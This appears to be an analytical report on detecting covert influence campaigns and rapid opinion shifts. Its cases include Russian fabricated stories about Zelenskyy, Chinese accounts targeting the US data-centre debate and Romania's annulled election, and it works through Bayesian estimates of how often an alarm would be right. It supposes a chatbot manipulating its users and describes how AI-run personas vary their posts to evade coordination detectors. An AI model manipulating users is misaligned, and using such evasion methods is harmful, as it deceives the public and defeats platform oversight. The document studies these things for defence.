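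OpenAI grades the impact of an operation on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. The scale has six categories based on how far material spreads, from staying within one community on one platform to prompting a government response or a risk of violence. None of the categories requires evidence that anyone's beliefs changed. OpenAI put the Burke Institute operation at the lower end of Category Three, for activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences. Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

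Even so, figures on reach can refute an alarm. A dozen channels with 20,000 followers each have at most 240,000 different followers. If all of them were German adults and each moved by 9.4 points, the average in the British experiments with openly persuasive AI, the German national average would move by about 0.03 points. These channels could not have caused a 3-point jump in German opinion on their own unless their followers had passed the message on to a hundred times as many people.

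### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

*State-sponsored agenda setting* provides the best evidence of a covert campaign's effect on public debate. It studies Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories. Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and other researchers at Clemson University examined stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, Olena Zelenska. Linvill and Warren explained the work in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026).

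The campaign relies on narrative laundering, which hides where a story came from. First the operators invent a story and place it online. Then influencers working for the campaign bring it to communities that are likely to believe it. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing its origin. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* gives the example of a story that Zelenska had spent $1,000,000 on Cartier jewellery and had got a sales employee fired. The Nation, a Nigerian news website, and other African news sites carried the story, and it spread on social media. The Clemson researchers concluded that it was a complete fabrication.

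The study covered 11 such stories, released over about a year and a half. They accused Zelenskyy of corruption, claiming he had bought luxuries such as a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti sports car. Each story contained words that people had hardly ever used in connection with him. For instance, nobody mentioned Cartier in posts about Zelenskyy before the jewellery story, which would be hard to discuss without using the word.

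This allowed the researchers to calculate, for the weeks before and after each story's release, the share of posts about Zelenskyy on X that contained the story's keywords. They also read a large sample of full posts to check their interpretation of the counts. Averaged over the stories, the share was practically zero before release, 7.5% in the first week after it and 1% in the second. Linvill rounds the 7.5% to 8% and says any marketing company would celebrate it.

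The researchers also had a language model label posts that linked Zelenskyy with corruption in general. The share of such posts rose from 10% before a story's release to about 17% in the week it spread. If all the keyword posts, 7.5% of the total, were about corruption, and the share among the remaining posts stayed at 10%, the overall share would be 16.8%, close to the observed figure. The stories therefore seem to have added the keyword posts to the debate without prompting much other talk of corruption.

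This design supports a causal conclusion much better than a general shift in opinion would. If trust in Zelenskyy had dropped by 7 points in one of those weeks, the cause could have been a military defeat, a real scandal or a change in who answered the poll, but none of these would make people write about Cartier. The researchers also knew when each story was released and looked for the same pattern on average across 11 stories, so one coincidental news event could not explain the result. Because the keywords were almost absent beforehand, the researchers hardly needed an estimate of normal fluctuation, which is hard to obtain for opinions.

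However, the figures count all kinds of posts, including those that debunked a story and those by the campaign's own influencers. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, and stories that nobody noticed are less likely to be well documented, so the average for all of the campaign's stories may be lower.

The method's larger weakness as an alarm is that the researchers knew what to look for. A monitor could search automatically for unusual words that suddenly appear beside a politician's name, but an accurate report of a real purchase would cause the same jump. The keyword counts measured how far the stories spread, but only tracing the stories to their source showed that they were part of a covert operation.

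### Influence without a change of belief

The Clemson researchers did not measure whether anyone believed the stories. Linvill says the campaign was trying to change what people talked about, which researchers call agenda setting, and not necessarily what they thought. If 7.5% of the posts about Zelenskyy concern a fabricated shopping trip, that leaves a smaller share for the war.

Agenda setting can affect policy without persuading the public. Linvill points out that policymakers may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. A legislator who sees corruption mentioned in one in six posts about Zelenskyy, instead of one in ten, might decide that voters are turning against aid to Ukraine, even if polls show no change. The stories also went first to communities that wanted to believe them. Someone who already considered Zelenskyy corrupt could share the jewellery story widely without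 changing their answers in a survey.

Other campaigns may aim mainly to confuse people. Investigators who expose fake accounts told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that bots bring in as many points of view as possible, even contradictory ones, to disrupt the conversation and create uncertainty about the news in general. Such a campaign might not change average opinion on any issue.

An alarm that tracks only beliefs would miss all of these effects. A monitor could add measures of attention, such as the share of posts on a topic or the share of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem. But attention also changes a lot with ordinary news, so an alarm would need other evidence to distinguish a covert campaign from a response to the news.

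### Varied AI personas and shrinking access to data

Coordination detection depends on accounts being more alike than independent people would be. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI accounts can avoid this similarity with realistic profile pictures, suitable slang and irregular posting times. Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts by shared images in their Hong Kong study and by posts in the same half-hour in their cryptocurrency fraud study, so neither method would link accounts that avoid both. For their election study, they used hashtags because they expected operators to paraphrase messages with a language model but keep the hashtags the same, though a modern AI agent could vary those too.

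AI can also make fake accounts harder to detect by giving each one its own personality. A hired worker running 50 accounts has little incentive to do this, but a language model can do it at almost no extra cost. A monitor could still compare the positions the accounts push over several months, since they must serve a common purpose, but members of a real movement share a purpose too. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train their swarms to imitate the statistics of real grassroots campaigns. To the extent that attackers succeed, any threshold low enough to flag the swarm will also flag real campaigns.

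Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms so that platforms can find weaknesses before attackers do. Evidence that does not depend on similarity between posts should also stay more reliable when attackers vary what they write. An AI company can still read an operator's instructions, and an instruction leaked into a post is just as revealing when the post is well written.

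Outside researchers have less access to data from X than they used to. Jackson and Hendrix say the data was cheaper and simpler to get when the platform was still Twitter. The investigators who spoke to The Record said that machine learning had helped their work dramatically until Twitter ended free access to its data, and that they were still struggling to recover.

The loss affects some methods more than others. The Clemson researchers could rely mostly on commercial services that count posts containing certain words, even where those services don't provide the posts themselves. Detecting coordination requires a record of what each account posted and when, and Pacheco and colleagues' search for cryptocurrency fraud covered 887,239 accounts. For outsiders, discovering an unknown network has therefore become harder than measuring the spread of a story they already know about.

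The platforms still have the full records, and X has taken down a network of 200,000 accounts. But without those records, outsiders cannot easily check whether a platform has identified the right accounts or how many it has missed. Government investigators may not be able to check either, since Jackson says the United States may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. After a belief alarm, the companies whose services the suspected campaign had used would therefore hold most of the evidence needed to confirm or refute it.

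## Rapid shifts that were blamed on manipulation

Prominent people blamed manipulation for two rapid shifts in opinion, but investigators established much less than the accusers assumed. American opinion turned against local data centres in 2025 and 2026, fast enough to trigger almost any alarm based on belief shifts. During that period, operators in China posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. In Romania, a candidate whom most polls had placed in single digits won the first round of the 2024 presidential election after a surge on TikTok, and a court cancelled the result.

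### The polls on data centres

Heatmap, an energy news site, asked registered voters four times in a year whether they would support a data centre near where they live. The wording never changed, but opposition rose from about 42% to 75%, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center recorded a smaller rise over a shorter period (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). Gallup first asked about the subject in March 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* contains the series that goes back furthest.

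The table lists the results in order. The fifth column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure.

| Poll | Date | Oppose | Support | Opponents as a share of those who took a side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | 26% | 51% | 34% | Change Research |
| Heatmap | August 2025 | 42% | 43% | 49% | NationofChange |
| Change Research | December 2025 | 52% | 36% | 59% | Change Research |
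| Heatmap | February 2026 | 51% | Not given | Not given | NationofChange |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% | 70% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | 27% | 72% | Jones |
| Change Research | April 2026 | 65% | 25–26% | 72% | Change Research |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71% | 21% | 77% | Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* |
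| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% | 81% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75% | Not given | Not given | NationofChange |

In March 2026, Gallup and Annenberg both asked Americans about data centres in their area, and their results were 22 points apart. Most of the gap arose because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, which about 30% did, while Gallup offered no neutral option. Among people who took a side, the two polls and Change Research's April survey agree to within about 2 points.

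Opposition also depends on distance. In April, 65% of Change Research's respondents opposed data centre construction in their local area, and 73 to 74% opposed it on property near their homes. The building's purpose has a less certain effect. In a poll published by ITIF, a technology think tank, Republican support was 54% for data centres that serve online banking and 46% for those that train AI. When Change Research asked its question with and without a mention of AI, national opposition differed by 4 points and local opposition barely differed.

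An investigator who compared Annenberg's 49% in March with Heatmap's 71% in May would see a jump of 22 points in about two months. Among people who took a side, the difference was only 7 points.

### A real and unusually fast change

The rise was real, since it appears in every series that repeated a question. Heatmap's and Change Research's polls are not fully independent, because Change Research's research arm conducts Heatmap's polling. Annenberg's survey came from a different company, and its other questions help check whether the rise came from a change in who answered. Between its two waves, the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the share who wanted more regulation stayed at about two-thirds. If the second sample had just contained more people who dislike technology companies,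 those answers should have changed too.

Opinion also shifted far faster than usual. Heatmap's 33-point rise in a year exceeds the largest one-year jump that Smith found in two decades of the General Social Survey, which was 27.1 points. Annenberg's 12-point shift in about four months would meet Smith's test for an exceptional year in a third of the time.

But those baselines come mostly from issues that Americans had argued about for years. Early in 2025, most voters told Change Research that they had heard little or nothing about data centres being built in their communities, and opinion can move much further when few people have a settled view. Gallup modelled its new question about data centres on an older one about local nuclear plants, which is the closest thing to a baseline. Opposition to local nuclear plants has never passed 63% since 2001. The comparison shows that data centres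 are unusually unpopular, but it is little help in judging how fast opinion on a new kind of building normally changes.

In Annenberg's surveys, support fell by 7 points and the neutral group shrank by about 5, so the movement came from supporters changing their minds as well as from neutral people taking a side.

### What the Chinese accounts did

The best evidence of an AI-assisted campaign is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June report that also described the invented immigrant personas. The operators of one group of accounts, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and cartoons on the theme that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. The operators seem to have worked for a private technology company whose clients were Chinese provincial governments.

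The operators took much of their material from real news. They asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power suppliers bid to guarantee enough electricity for a future year, and posted the results on X with links to real articles. A second group of accounts attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because the posts stayed on one platform and most got little or no visible response.

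On 27 August, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that around 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, whose group at Clemson had measured the spread of the Zelenskyy stories, then looked for the posts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how he took an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", from X's screenshots and searched for it in an archive that keeps data from suspended accounts.

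The search returned 90 posts, all from January 2026. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and concluded that "No real humans saw these posts about data centers". X had apparently suspended the accounts after two or three posts each. The search covered only one hashtag, so there may have been more posts. Even so, the Zelenskyy stories had spread much further.

OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so the two disclosures may describe the same campaign, as DiResta suspects in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. An investigator should not count them as independent confirmation. DiResta also notes that X did not say how many people the 200 accounts reached or what the other 199,800 were doing.

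According to a news item carried by Radio Big Boy (2026), Graphika linked 119 fake accounts on 10 platforms to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, and the accounts posted AI-generated messages and images about AI and data centres. The item gives no figures for the accounts' audience.

### The case for a serious foreign role

People who take the threat seriously can point to a precedent. In 2022, covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to rare-earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma, according to a brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Beijing had named both rare earths and AI as priority industries in its five-year plan, which makes the motive plausible.

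Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly driving opposition to U.S. data centres, as Scott (2026) reports in *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*. Their letter to the FBI and White House advisers cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but that estimate doesn't show how much of the opposition was foreign. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that places trying to build data centres were "getting bombarded with foreign-directed propaganda", but offered no concrete evidence, according to Fortune (2026).

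A better argument is that investigators may be catching only the clumsy campaigns. OpenAI notes that an earlier Chinese plan for covert operations emphasised Chinese models that operators run on their own computers. OpenAI's records would not cover that use, so the absence of a larger campaign from them is only weak evidence that none exists.

Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, documented a wider range of activity by Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources in the first half of 2026. But *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly all the examples translated, reposted or commented on the work of American journalists and researchers, often for audiences outside the United States. When Richards asked about effects, Alethea replied that the analysis "does not attempt to measure impact." Even *How China Is Meddling in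 America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026), which calls for vigilance against Beijing, says that the campaign OpenAI found seems to have had little effect.

In June, Linvill, a sceptic who looks for such campaigns professionally, said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Masley, a blogger who follows data centre politics, reviewed the main reports and concluded that they describe only ineffective bot farms, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds fringe groups. Masley accepts that these groups, alongside many angry residents, helped to block a project in one or two places.

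Financial and political interests affect who alleges manipulation. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were working for the Chinese government, later said he had none, and now faces a defamation suit. OpenAI and X's owner also need data centres. A larger threat would have suited OpenAI better, so its finding that the campaign reached almost nobody is more credible.

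### Timing, reach and domestic causes

Much of the shift came before the posts that Linvill found, which date from January 2026. Opposition in Change Research's surveys doubled from 26% to 52% between March and December 2025. Timing alone does not rule out the campaign as a cause of the rest, because Heatmap recorded its fastest rise, 20 points in about three months, after February.

The campaign's small reach makes it a very poor explanation for that part too. If the United States has about 260 million adults, Annenberg's 12-point rise represents some 31 million additional opponents, so each of the 90 posts would have had to persuade almost 350,000 people. An undiscovered campaign would face a similar problem. In Velez and colleagues' study, an open conversation with a chatbot moved 21% of people to the other side, one of the strongest effects on record. The opposition Heatmap measured rose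 by 29 points between August and May, so even one such conversation with every voter in the country would not have been enough.

Opposition to data centres has obvious domestic causes. Utilities had been raising prices, and one resident of Oneonta, New York, told a public meeting that a monthly bill had gone from $250 to $529 in nine months. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted $4.3 billion of transmission projects approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centres in seven states. Grid operators charged more than 95% of that cost to customers in general. By August 2026, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres. Half of the opponents who explained their view to Gallup mentioned the resources data centres use, and about a fifth mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. More than half of the voters polled for Heatmap's *Most Americans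 Want a National Data Center Moratorium* held data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices.

Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a poll in which only 8% of data centre opponents knew of one near their home. Most must have formed their opinion from news, politicians, friends or social media, so persuasion could easily have influenced them. Much of that persuasion happened openly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to halt construction, and Steve Bannon attacked AI from the right.

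Hostility to AI could explain why so many people object to data centres, but it explains the recent rise in opposition less well. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a University of Virginia survey experiment in which people seemed to judge warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants on their merits, but judged a proposed data centre by their opinion of the AI industry. However, Annenberg found that views of AI had not changed, and that people who used AI heavily were about as opposed to local data centres as people who never used it (60% and 64%). A better test of what caused the rise in opposition would compare places where electricity bills rose quickly with places where they did not.

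A belief alarm would therefore have correctly detected an unusually fast change in American opinion, and a search for covert accounts would have found some. Those accounts were manipulative because they hid who was speaking and why, even when they linked to accurate news. But the accusation fails where it claims that they caused the shift. Covert campaigns often take up issues on which opinion is already changing, so finding one during a fast shift is weak evidence that it caused the shift.

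### Romania's cancelled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won 22.9% of the vote in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, though most published polls had put him in single digits. Part of the gap was due to polling error rather than a sudden change of mind. One exit poll, which asked people who had just voted in Romania, gave him only 16%. Votes from abroad account for some of the difference between that figure and his result. The rest suggests that his supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters or that the pollsters reached too few of them, and the same problem probably affected the earlier polls.

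President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents on 4 December. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, including nearly 800 created in 2016 and barely used since. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. The documents compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere but contained no public proof that Russia had run this one.

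On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. The published evidence on AI was thin. The documents mostly concerned coordinated accounts, instructions on the messaging app Telegram, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system. A recommendation algorithm is a form of AI, and it may have amplified the campaign, but nobody showed that it was pursuing a hidden aim of its own. The Romanian case is therefore stronger evidence about covert promotion than about persuasion by language models.

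Later in December, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the funding for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition with its own candidate. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters under their videos supplied Georgescu's name. The party denied that it had meant to help him. Investigators who attributed the whole surge to one foreign operation would have blamed the wrong people for part of it.

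In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published an urgent report on cancelled elections. It did not rule on the facts in Romania. It said that courts should annul an election only in very exceptional circumstances, that their decisions should set out the violations and the evidence, and that classified intelligence should not be the sole basis for annulment. It also warned that violations through online campaigning are particularly hard to prove. The Romanian documents, for example, include counts of accounts and payments but no estimate of how many votes these changed.

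In March 2025, officials barred Georgescu from the new election. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in the first round in May but lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, who took 53.6%. Georgescu and Simion together had received about 37% in November. Anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's vote, but a nationalist share that large, after months of publicity about the TikTok campaign, suggests that most of the support was genuine. The campaign may have mainly affected which nationalist those voters chose. In September 2025, prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial over an alleged plot against the constitutional order. Those charges concern what he and others allegedly planned after the annulment, so even a conviction would not show how many votes the online campaign won.

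Using polls to detect rapid belief shifts would have been of little use in Romania, because the polls missed most of Georgescu's support until people voted. By then, the only remedy was to cancel the result.

### Russian bots and the Yandex strikes

Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centres in the second week of October 2026. Within a day of the third strike, a claim appeared on X that the attacks had silenced Russia's bots. The claim went viral, and six of the most shared posts drew a combined 6.3 million views, according to Graphika. It reversed the usual argument by treating a sudden fall in activity as proof of manipulation. President Zelenskyy repeated the idea at a conference in Warsaw, saying there was less hate online "because there were fewer bots" (Allnutt, 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*).

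The chart that most people cited, from the internet company Cloudflare, showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Most of that traffic comes from crawlers, programs that index websites for Yandex's search engine, and the chart did not count fake accounts that imitate people on social media. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, traces the mistake to the word "bot", which covers both crawlers and fake accounts.

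A Czech member of the European Parliament shared a chart of AfD activity dropping by 56%, but the chart named no platform or source. Graphika found a fall of 4% among AfD-related accounts. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts, compared with 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so a 56% drop would have been outside the normal range. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, where people may simply have lost access to services.

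The company LetsData checked the Russia-linked networks it was already tracking and found that they kept their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). This tests the claim more directly than Graphika's data, because Graphika's communities include many ordinary supporters whose activity could hide a small drop in bot activity.

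An internet outage can provide good evidence of where a network's operators are if investigators have already identified the network. The Forward's *When Iran's internet went down during its war with Israel* describes accounts that had been posting about British politics since May 2025. According to Cyabra, an Israeli company that detects disinformation, the accounts went silent for 16 days after Israel struck Iran on 13 June. Someone posting from Britain would have had no reason to stop when Iran's internet failed, so the silence helped to show where the operators were. It could not show whether any British reader had believed the posts.

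## How often an alarm would be wrong

The useful measure is precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how well the alarm distinguishes manipulation from other causes of rapid shifts and on how common manipulation is among the cases the monitor checks. Famous accusations of manipulation are a poor guide to precision because hardly anyone looks back at the rapid shifts that nobody blamed on manipulation.

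### Precision and prevalence

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the precision of any alarm:

precision = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

Here b is the prevalence of manipulation, the share of all cases in which it occurred. The alarm flags a share s of those cases and a share f of the others. Correct alarms therefore make up a share bs of all cases, and false positives make up a share (1 − b)f.

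Suppose a monitor tracks 250 topics for a year, or 1,000 topic-quarters (one topic over three months). Assume for illustration that covert AI campaigns shift opinion in 2% of these topic-quarters, and that the alarm flags half of those and 5% of the rest.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation shifted opinion | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| It did not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

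Only 10 of the 59 alarms are correct, a precision of about 17%. The 49 false positives include chance jumps in the data and real shifts caused by news events or honest campaigns.

Suppose an AI manipulates one in every 1,000 of a chatbot's users, and an alarm for individuals catches 80% of them and flags 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 800 people correctly and 49,950 wrongly, so about 1.6% of its flags would be right. This alarm catches a larger share of manipulation than the first, but each flag is about a tenth as likely to be right, because manipulation is 20 times rarer here. For half its flags to be right, it could flag no more than 0.08% of the users who weren't manipulated.

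Nobody knows the true prevalence of manipulation in either setting. The next table shows how much prevalence affects the share of alarms that are wrong in the first example, assuming the alarm still catches half of all manipulation.

| Topic-quarters with manipulation | Precision if the alarm flags 5% of the rest | Precision if it flags 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 17% | 51% |
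| 10% | 53% | 85% |

Reducing false positives raises precision more than catching more campaigns does. If the first alarm caught every campaign but still flagged 5% of the other cases, its precision would rise only to 29%.

Assuming an alarm would catch half of all campaigns is also optimistic, since many campaigns would shift the national average too little for a poll to detect. If the alarm flagged only 6% of manipulated cases and 5% of the others, its precision would be 2.4%, hardly better than picking topics at random.

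The individual example is probably too favourable as well. In the DISARM experiment, about 35% of people who talked to a manipulative chatbot without warnings moved at least 25 points toward its aim. On a 100-point question with a reliability of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 25, about 10% of people whose views had not changed would appear to move that far in the same direction. At these rates and the same prevalence, about one alarm in 280 would be correct.

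### Adding a second piece of evidence

An investigator would not normally stop at the alarm. The likelihood ratio measures how much any further evidence should count. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if manipulation occurred than if it did not. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the first example, 20 topic-quarters involve manipulation for every 980 that don't, so the odds of manipulation start at 1 to 49. The alarm is ten times as likely to go off with manipulation as without it (50% against 5%), so an alarm raises the odds to 10 to 49. If investigators then find covert accounts pushing opinion in the direction it moved, and that discovery is 20 times as likely with manipulation as without it, the odds rise to 200 to 49, a probability of about 80%.

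Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the alarm and the discovery of covert accounts are independent given whether manipulation occurred. In particular, among topics that no campaign has shifted, investigators must be no more likely to find covert accounts when opinion is changing quickly than when it is stable.

That condition probably fails, because people who run covert campaigns choose subjects that already make people angry. The threat analysis company Alethea told Richards that the usual method is to "find a raw nerve" and then repeat what people are already saying about it. It added that foreign operators often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they have realised they don't need to. Such a campaign will tend to appear wherever opinion is changing for other reasons, as happened in the American debate over data centres.

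Suppose investigators would find covert accounts on 40% of the topics that a campaign had shifted and on 2% of quiet topics. A likelihood ratio of 20 might come from comparing these two rates. But suppose they would also find such accounts on 20% of the topics where opinion was moving fast for innocent reasons. Because we already know from the alarm that opinion is moving, the right comparison is 40% against 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds of manipulation then rise from 10:49 to only 20:49, so the probability is 29% instead of 80%.

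The search can create more dependence, because investigators look harder at a topic after an alarm, and a harder search finds more fake accounts. To measure this effect, they could search some topics that had not triggered an alarm, using the same methods and amount of time. If they found fake accounts about as often there, finding them on the flagged topic would be very weak evidence that the alarm was right.

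The timing and reach of the covert posts are more useful evidence because they help to distinguish a campaign that caused a shift from one that only joined in. This evidence can also lower the probability that a campaign caused the shift. Suppose investigators learn that the covert posts had almost no audience, which would be true of 5% of the campaigns that shift opinion and 90% of those that only join in. The likelihood ratio is then 1/18, and the probability falls from 29% back to about 2%.

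### Sudden conversion and the cult dispute

In the 1970s, many parents in America and Britain saw an adult son or daughter suddenly join a new religious movement and concluded that someone had tampered with their child's mind. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman popularised the name "snapping" for this change in a 1978 book. They described it as a sudden, traumatic break in awareness, after which the convert could seem like a different person.

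*United States v. Fishman* (1990), a ruling by a federal court in northern California, traces the older term "brainwashing" to Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA operative who wanted to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein then studied former prisoners and concluded that "coercive persuasion" was real and very effective. The psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe later applied the theory to religious groups that did not hold anyone by force.

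The sociologist Eileen Barker measured how often the supposed technique worked. In 1979, more than a thousand people attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area (Barker, 2011, *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*). About 90% did not join. Most of those who joined left by their own choice within two years, and by then fewer than 4% of the attendees were still members. An American psychologist who followed 104 potential converts at around the same time got very similar results.

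Families and journalists had mostly seen the converts, so they couldn't know how many people had heard the same lectures and gone home. Seeing mostly converts also distorted their idea of the movement's size. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chair of an anti-cult group objected that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker replied that both could be true, since so many people joined and then left.

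Research on former members had a similar problem. In one survey by Conway and colleagues, 70% of respondents had left after deprogramming, in which people hired by a convert's family tried to talk the convert out of the new faith, often after a kidnapping. These respondents had probably heard that the group had brainwashed them. Critics disagreed about the statistics in this research too, and one reanalysis concluded that Conway and Siegelman had slightly understated the harm cults did to their members.

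Deprogramming also shows why speed is a poor sign of who is manipulating whom. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California described how recruiters approached David Molko, a law graduate, in January 1979. He became a formal member of the Unification Church more than two months later. Deprogrammers then abducted him as he left his bar examination, and he gave up the church after three days. An alarm based on speed would have responded more strongly to the deprogramming than to the recruitment. Conway and Siegelman used "snapping" for sudden departures as well as sudden conversions.

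The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* reports that the court voted 6 to 1 to let Molko and another former member, Tracy Leal, sue the church for fraud. Molko had asked whether the group was religious, and the recruiters had said no. They told him the truth on his 12th day of continuous activities, and told Leal after 22 days. For the purposes of the appeal, the church conceded that its members had knowingly lied about its identity to draw people in.

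The church argued that its lie no longer mattered because both plaintiffs had learned the truth before joining. The plaintiffs replied that by then the church had made them unable to refuse. The court called brainwashing controversial and left it to a trial to decide whether this had happened, but it rejected their claims of false imprisonment. A California appeal court later relied on the same ruling in a case against the Hare Krishna movement, in which a jury had awarded $32.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules* reports that the appeal court rejected the brainwashing claim because the movement had not physically restrained the young woman.

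In *Fishman*, a man charged with mail fraud wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. The judge excluded their theory because it lacked general acceptance among psychologists and sociologists, writing that at best the experts "disagree as to whether or not there is agreement". The American Psychological Association had appointed Singer to lead a task force on deceptive persuasion, then rejected its report for lacking scientific merit and rigour. The association had also signed a brief against the theory in Molko's case, then withdrawn. In a memorandum quoted by CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions, it explained that it withdrew for procedural reasons and had never judged the brief inaccurate. The American Sociological Association withdrew from a similar brief without backing either side.

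The judge also proposed a test of coercion based on how most people respond in the same situation, since nobody can observe a loss of free will directly. Most people give money to a mugger with a knife, while only some give to a harmless beggar. By that test, Barker's workshops were much closer to begging than to mugging. Investigators could apply the same test to a suspected AI system by looking at everyone who used it, including users whose beliefs did not change.

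People who still defend the idea of coercive persuasion answer that nobody claimed it worked on everyone. They consider a lasting conversion rate of almost 4% remarkable, since only about 1% of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward at the end, and those people went home to their old jobs and families. The comparison is uneven, because people who agree to a residential workshop are probably more interested than people in a stadium. Still, Barker's figures refute only the claim that the techniques were irresistible or irreversible. They don't show how many people would have joined after hearing the same teaching without the pressure.

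Defenders of the idea of mind control define it by the conditions a group imposes, not by the results, so even on their theory a sudden conversion would not prove it. The sociologist Stephen Kent has argued that brainwashing is more useful for keeping members than for recruiting them. If so, its main effect is to keep people from changing their minds, and an alarm for rapid change would miss it.

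Sociologists have never settled the argument over brainwashing. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, blame the discipline's lack of shared theories, which lets political values influence how researchers respond to disagreements. Kent takes part in the dispute himself, but the explanation fits both sides. Molko and Leal could base their fraud claim on specific lies told on specific days, which left much less to argue about than a convert's state of mind.

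### Referrals to Prevent

Britain's Prevent programme provides a more recent record of people reporting others they suspect of adopting dangerous beliefs. It aims to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have a legal duty to look out for people at risk, and members of the public can also make referrals. A referral does not require a sudden change in belief, so Prevent is only a partial precedent for an alarm based on speed.

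According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist police officers then assess the referral and decide whether to send it to a Channel panel, a local group that can include teachers, social workers and doctors as well as police. The panel may adopt the case and offer support such as mentoring or religious guidance, which the person can refuse.

Prevent received 10,293 referrals between October 2024 and September 2025, 39% more than in the year before and the most recorded in any 12 months (Rennolds, 2026, *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*). Panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If every adoption counted as a correct alarm, Prevent's precision would be 18%, which is close to the 17% in the invented example only by coincidence.

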